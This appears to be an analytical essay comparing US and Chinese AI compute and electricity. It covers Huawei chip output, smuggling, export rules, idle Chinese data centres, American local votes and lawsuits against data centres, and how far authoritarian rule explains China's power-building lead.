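All these figures are estimates. Epoch AI's researchers look for finished roofs, spinning fans and vapour above cooling towers in satellite images. They estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, and its chips from the power, company statements and what the owner could have bought. Epoch AI warns that the cooling estimates can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, though they were within a factor of 1.5 wherever the researchers could check. If Horinger had twice the estimated compute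 and Colossus 2 only half, Horinger would still have less than a third of Colossus 2's compute. The figure of 2.1 kW is less certain, because the estimates of power and chips at Horinger are not independent.

### Ways round the chip shortage

Huawei is responding by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 Ascend chips with fast optical connections, compared with 72 chips in Nvidia's standard rack. Huawei plans to ship a "SuperPoD" of 8,192 chips at the end of 2026. Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, said in September 2025 that a cluster of more than 500,000 Ascend 950s would outdo Musk's Colossus, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost.

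Cheap electricity helps China run large numbers of inefficient chips, but the supply of chips still limits how much computing power it can link together. A 500,000-chip cluster would use a third of Huawei's 2026 output, and if each chip has half the computing power of an H100, the cluster would have less than a quarter of Colossus 2's compute. Huawei also can't connect every chip in a SuperPoD to every other at full speed, so the software has to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

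Huawei's software has been a weakness. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI labs, tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. There have been signs of progress since then. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

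Smuggling has probably helped China more than linking chips has. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, about a third of China's compute, though the number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Trade records suggest that some came through Malaysia. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Customs data can easily miss smuggled chips, but even if Epoch AI's 10 per cent figure for China left out all of them, adding them would raise China's share only to about 14 per cent.

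Smuggled memory could also help Huawei. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei obtained ten times as much foreign HBM in 2028 as Chinese suppliers could sell it, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

The United States could also sell China the chips. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, which calculates about as fast as an H100 but has better memory. McGuire considered a scenario in which Nvidia sold China three million of them in 2026. That would be more than three times Huawei's output for the year, and more compute than he thought China could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. Beijing would also have to approve sales on that scale, since it tells Chinese companies which foreign chips they may buy. The chip shortage therefore depends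 on political decisions that could change much faster than a country can build power stations.

Chinese companies have also been able to legally rent American chips in data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) said the aim was to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get round the existing controls.

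Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count as one. Those already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. It is too new to have had much measurable effect. If it works, Chinese companies will depend more heavily on the chips inside China.

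The supply of those chips should grow, especially after 2028. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year in 2030, at least 13 times its 2026 output. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Huawei also plans to stack logic dies, which would fit in more transistors without making them smaller. Its first AI chip made this way is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips.

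China is also planning much larger data centres than Horinger. DeepSeek intends to build one of about 1 GW at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that it could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of the better Ascend 950s there, depending on how many Huawei can make. Those chips would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what Horinger has now. Filling the whole gigawatt at Horinger's efficiency would take nearly 480,000, more than half of Huawei's 2026 output. Meanwhile, the record for compute at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

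### Whether compute decides the contest

In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) rated China level with the G7 and its partners in AI models but judged the G7 side dominant in chips and cloud computing. These ratings suggest that compute doesn't decide everything, because Chinese models would then be far worse than American ones.

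One reason may be that better algorithms have mattered more than bigger training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in what models can do. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train.

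Horinger could handle a training run of that size. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second at the 16-bit precision often used in training, and large runs typically achieve perhaps 40 per cent of that maximum. At that rate, 81,000 H100-equivalents would finish 10^26 calculations in about five weeks. If Huawei's software allowed only 20 per cent, the run would take about ten weeks. So China already has enough compute to train a model on the scale of most of Claude's 2026 releases, though its labs would also need to know how.

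But finding out how to train such a model also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tried to estimate how much a shortage slows research. *Why America Wins* describes the group's model, in which a lab gains a thousand times as many first-rate researchers but no more chips, and progress speeds up only 25-fold. On that reasoning, China could not make up for its lack of chips with a few times more engineers. The 25-fold figure comes from a model rather than from evidence about real labs, and the group accepts that good algorithms leak quickly from one company to another. Leaks help the country with less compute, because it can copy a method without repeating all the failed experiments.

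China could also concentrate its chips. The AI Futures Project, which estimated that China had 15 per cent of the world's compute, imagined Beijing putting two-thirds of that into a single national project. America's largest company would have 15 to 20 per cent of the world's compute, at most twice as much as the Chinese project. The group expected this to leave China three to six months behind through 2028, and did not expect energy to be a major obstacle for America by then. But if the decisive advances come in the 2030s, the group thinks China will be in a strong position, because by then it may make large numbers of its own chips and will have the electricity to run them.

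Running models for users also takes a great deal of compute, and an algorithm that reduces the compute needed for training does not remove the need for chips to answer users' requests. DeepSeek plans to use its 160,000 Huawei chips at Ulanqab to run models, not train them. If Wang is right that countries will gain most from AI by spreading it through their economies, the chip shortage could hurt China's use of AI more than its ability to invent it.

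## How much of the difference comes from the political system

China adds about ten times as much generating capacity a year as the United States but has perhaps a seventh as much AI compute. The same party governs China's power stations and data centres, so authoritarian rule cannot by itself explain why the country leads in adding generating capacity but trails in AI compute.

China builds more than the United States in electricity, but not in AI data centres. People often assume that it builds more because nobody can stop its government. That claim needs its own evidence, because the two countries also differ in how fast their demand for electricity grows, who owns their grids and what their factories make.

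### What the Chinese state does for data centres

Beijing's main tool is its plan for where data centres should go, called "Eastern Data, Western Computing". The programme names eight national hubs and requires its new data centres to get more than 80 per cent of their power from green sources, according to Zhao, Fan and Han in *China's AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid*, a cover story for the Chinese business magazine Caixin. The state also owns the grid companies, so it can have them build capacity before customers arrive. In Gui'an, a data-centre district in Guizhou, local power authorities built a 500-kilovolt substation to double the area's grid capacity.

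Chinese grid construction is not especially quick. Zhao and colleagues report that a large computing centre takes 8 to 24 months to build, while planning, approving and building a substation takes three to five years. An expert on Chinese technology told Fortune in 2025 that people in China regard power for data centres as a "solved problem". That seems right for the country as a whole but less so for some cities. In Datong, an old coal city in the north, computing already accounts for 26 per cent of the load on the local grid.

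China's energy plan for 2026 to 2030, published in June 2026, treats computing as electricity demand that officials should plan and connect directly to wind and solar farms. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, argues that Beijing wants data centres to use up surplus renewable power. The largest clusters are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, where grid operators turn away a lot of wind and solar output. If Ma is right, the government is building data centres partly to help its power industry.

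*China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that Beijing also encourages local governments to build "moderately ahead" of demand, and that more than 30 cities are developing AI computing centres. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia reportedly cut electricity bills by up to half for large centres that use Chinese chips. Even that may not cover the extra power these chips need. Horinger uses about two and a half times as much power per unit of compute as Colossus 2, so at half price its electricity would still cost a quarter more per unit of compute. New guidelines also require any data centre with government support to use only Chinese chips, and unfinished projects to remove foreign ones.

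### Idle data centres and refused chips

Local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators launched more than 500 AI data centres in 2023 and 2024, and over 150 were running by early 2025, according to an MIT Technology Review investigation summarised in EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*. AIwire's *China's Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) traces the investigation's most quoted figure, that up to 80 per cent of the new computing capacity was idle, to Chinese news outlets. That figure is an upper limit. TechRadar's *Like with EVs, China could flood its domestic market* reports that many data centres run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, which is still very low.

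The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, blames competition between provinces for data centres built in places without enough fibre-optic cable, skilled staff or local customers. Officials wanted growth and Beijing's approval, so they offered subsidies and cheap rent. Shaanxi, which was not one of the chosen hubs, built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one. An executive told Zhao and colleagues that sending a full training dataset from east to west over the network might take months, and that companies sometimes transport the hard drives instead.

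Xi Jinping eventually rebuked local officials, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. Beijing barred new large data centres from cities where existing ones ran at less than half capacity. It also began planning a national network to sell surplus computing power, Tom's Hardware reported.

A year later China was short of computing power. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) reports that by April Chinese AI companies were limiting access and raising prices. Alibaba's Qwen unit had suspended non-essential work over the Spring Festival to free up capacity. By March 2026 Chinese users were consuming more than 140 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) a day, over a thousand times as many as in early 2024.

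The shortage partly justifies building ahead of demand, and some of the empty centres may yet fill up. But in 2026 Zhao and colleagues still found centres that had run at 10 to 20 per cent of capacity for years. Many western sites do storage and general-purpose computing, which does little to help a company short of AI chips. Local officials had overbuilt what China could already supply easily.

Beijing has kept out chips that Chinese companies want. About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November 2026 because the government would not approve large-scale imports, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At about one H100-equivalent each, they have more than seven times the computing power of Horinger, or about two-thirds that of all the chips Huawei will make in 2026. The state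 broadcaster CGTN (2026) put China's total AI computing capacity in March at 1.88 million petaflops. If that figure uses 16-bit precision, it equals about 1.9 million H100s, and the chips in Hong Kong would add almost a third. Nvidia may not supply any more, since it has stopped selling AI chips to China despite having American approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

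In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, Graylin says that China is slowing its own AI labs by restricting these purchases. Beijing could reply that a country should not depend on a supplier that keeps changing its export rules. Guaranteed customers should also encourage Chinese chipmakers to invest, but they will do little for output in the next year or so because Huawei is short of memory rather than buyers.

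### Voters, courts and permits in the United States

American voters can stop a data centre directly, and in 2026 they began doing so. In April, Port Washington, a Milwaukee suburb, voted by about two to one to restrict future projects. *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) calls this the first vote of its kind. On 3 November, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures, 21 of them in Ohio, and went against data centres in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that residents of Piqua, an Ohio city of 20,000 where Meta plans a site of up to 1.4 GW, removed the mayor and two commissioners who had backed it. An NBC exit poll found that 76 per cent of voters would oppose a new data centre in their community.

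*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the votes to anger over utility bills and pollution. In response to similar complaints, New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on very large data centres in July, and the governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses. Georgia's voters also gave Democrats control of the state's utility commission for the first time since 1996, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

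Texas matters most, because about a quarter of America's planned AI construction is there. Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*, reports that Governor Abbott signed a tax break for data centres in 2015 and was calling Texas the "epicenter of AI development" as late as November 2025. As rural opposition grew, he ordered the state's environmental agency on 21 September 2026 to stop issuing permits for data centres. The agency's automated system kept approving some until campaigners noticed. Abbott lost the election, and by 16 November the agency was issuing permits again. One of the first was for a 750-megawatt gas plant to serve a SpaceX data centre.

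His successor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on 19 January 2027 and has promised a moratorium on new permits until the legislature passes protections for residents. Such laws would not generally take effect before September. Sites already under construction in Texas include Nexus Hubbard, a 6.4 GW project meant mostly for Anthropic. Much of the work at these sites might continue during a freeze on new permits.

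Goldman Sachs estimates that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity. If none of that capacity were built and none of its chips went elsewhere, America would add 55 per cent of the compute it plans to. That would still be about four times what China adds, assuming each country's planned additions are proportional to its recent share of world compute (72 per cent for America and 10 per cent for China).

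Both sides in these disputes use lawyers. Hill County, apparently the first in Texas to pass a data center moratorium, dropped it within a week of a developer's lawsuit (Tom's Hardware, *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*). A North Carolina judge exempted one developer, which had already spent $11 million on its plans, from a county's one-year ban (Law360, *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*). A California court found too little evidence of an immediate threat to justify Imperial County's emergency moratorium (Dodd, 2026, *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze*).

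Developers have lost cases too. Another Texas judge let Hood County keep reviewing two projects whose backers wanted automatic approval (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking automatic approval of proposed data centers*). A federal court mostly dismissed a challenge to Nashville's moratorium (Akers, *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*). In all five cases, developers went to court because elected local officials had blocked them. This is nearly the reverse of Wang's account, in which lawyers stop what officials want to build.

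Wind power shows the same pattern at the federal level. In January 2025 Trump suspended new federal permits for wind farms, and in August his administration halted Revolution Wind, a project off Rhode Island that was about 80 per cent complete. A federal judge let work resume a month later, and another struck down the permit freeze in December.

In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order to speed up data-centre construction. It directed federal agencies to shorten environmental reviews of large projects and offer federal land for them. The Supreme Court had already narrowed such reviews that May. These changes have probably made little difference to most projects, because local governments control zoning and states issue most air and water permits.

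Even so, private companies working under American law have installed most of the world's AI compute, and they build their largest sites about as fast as Chinese companies do. Local democracy had not slowed the industry much by the end of 2026, but opposition on this scale was new and its effects will take time to appear.

### Demand, ownership and factories

Faster growth in demand is the simplest explanation for China's lead in electricity. Gao Xing, a utilities analyst at China Securities, told Zhao and colleagues that American demand was flat for two decades, so companies invested too little in the grid. China's consumption passed 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2025 and grows by about 5 per cent a year. If AI added 100 terawatt-hours of demand in a single year, consumption would rise by 1 per cent in China and by 2.4 per cent in America, where that would exceed recent annual growth from all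 sources.

America's history supports the explanation based on demand. In the 1950s and 1960s its electricity use grew by around 7 per cent a year, and utilities built enough to double supply every decade, under the same constitution as today. But the country passed its main environmental laws around 1970, and demand slowed after the oil shock of 1973, so it's hard to say which did more to end the boom. Politics can also affect demand. Cheap state credit for Chinese heavy industry created some of the demand that Chinese power stations now meet.

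Public ownership helps China's grid companies build lines that may not pay for years. Democracies can do this too. France's state-owned utility, EDF, began a huge reactor programme in 1974, and by 1990 France got about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. But public ownership does not guarantee spare capacity. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority supplies Memphis, where xAI could at first get only 8 megawatts.

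China's equipment industry is another large advantage. Ma reports that China exported 68 GW of solar panels in March 2026 alone, more than all the large-scale capacity the United States added in 2025. American developers wait years for gas turbines. Subsidies helped build China's industry, but so did fierce competition between firms. American tariffs also keep out most Chinese panels, a choice an elected government made and could reverse.

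Stage of development probably works mostly through these other causes, since a country that is still industrialising needs more electricity every year and has a reason to make the equipment. Together, these causes could explain most of China's lead in electricity without reference to authoritarian rule. They do less to explain how easily China gets new power lines built across several provinces.

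### Comparisons within each country

One way to hold the political system constant is to compare places inside the same country. Texas has more operating data centres than any state except Virginia (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). In Northern Virginia, which is part of the PJM regional grid, the wait for power can be up to seven years. Texas runs its own grid, largely outside federal regulation. Texas lets power plants connect before the grid has every upgrade they might need, and cuts their output when the lines are full.

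Texas and Virginia share a federal constitution, Congress and Supreme Court, so these can't explain why Texas connects new plants faster. State and grid rules evidently matter a good deal. The comparison can't show how much, because Texas also has more sun, wind, gas and empty land, while Northern Virginia had already filled much of its grid with data centres. Nor does it show whether America could build as fast as China if every state copied Texas. The 2026 election also showed that the politics of a welcoming state can change quickly.

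Chinese provinces vary just as much under one party. Zhongwei, in Ningxia, has attracted six of the country's ten leading computing companies. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, is only 300 kilometres from Beijing, so its data centres can answer some requests from there almost instantly. Guizhou is much further from the main customers. The Strategist says that Guizhou has not made a profit on its data centres despite huge subsidies, and that corruption has troubled its big-data industry.

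Distance to customers probably explains much of why Ulanqab does better than Guizhou. Authoritarian rule can't explain the difference, since both places have it. Shaanxi's 22 data centres suggest that local ambition, as well as orders from Beijing, drives construction. But every province has the same party and the same system for promoting officials, so comparing them can't show what Chinese governors would build if they had to win elections.

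### The best case on each side

Long-distance power lines are the best evidence that authoritarian rule helps. No province can hold up a line from Xinjiang to Anhui for long if Beijing wants it, and landowners have little chance of stopping it in court. SunZia, a line of about 890 kilometres from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 17 years to get its permits. Faster growth in demand would have made SunZia more valuable, but agencies and landowners could still have delayed it. If AI's need for power keeps growing for decades and China solves its chip problem, the ability to build such lines could be very valuable.

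The same lack of vetoes is also an argument that authoritarian rule hinders China. Nobody in Guizhou could vote out the officials who built data centres without customers, and Xi's rebuke came after the money had been spent. Chinese technology companies have also had to accept a chip policy that many plainly dislike. Ma suggests that they spend much less than American companies partly because they rely on state-backed data centres. If so, public building may have displaced some private investment that would have gone to better sites.

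For AI in 2026, the second case is stronger, because China already has enough electricity and badly needs chips. Obstruction in the United States is also easier to get around. If Meta loses its site in Piqua, it can put the chips in another town or state, with some delay. When Beijing refuses to import H200s, no Chinese province can let them in.
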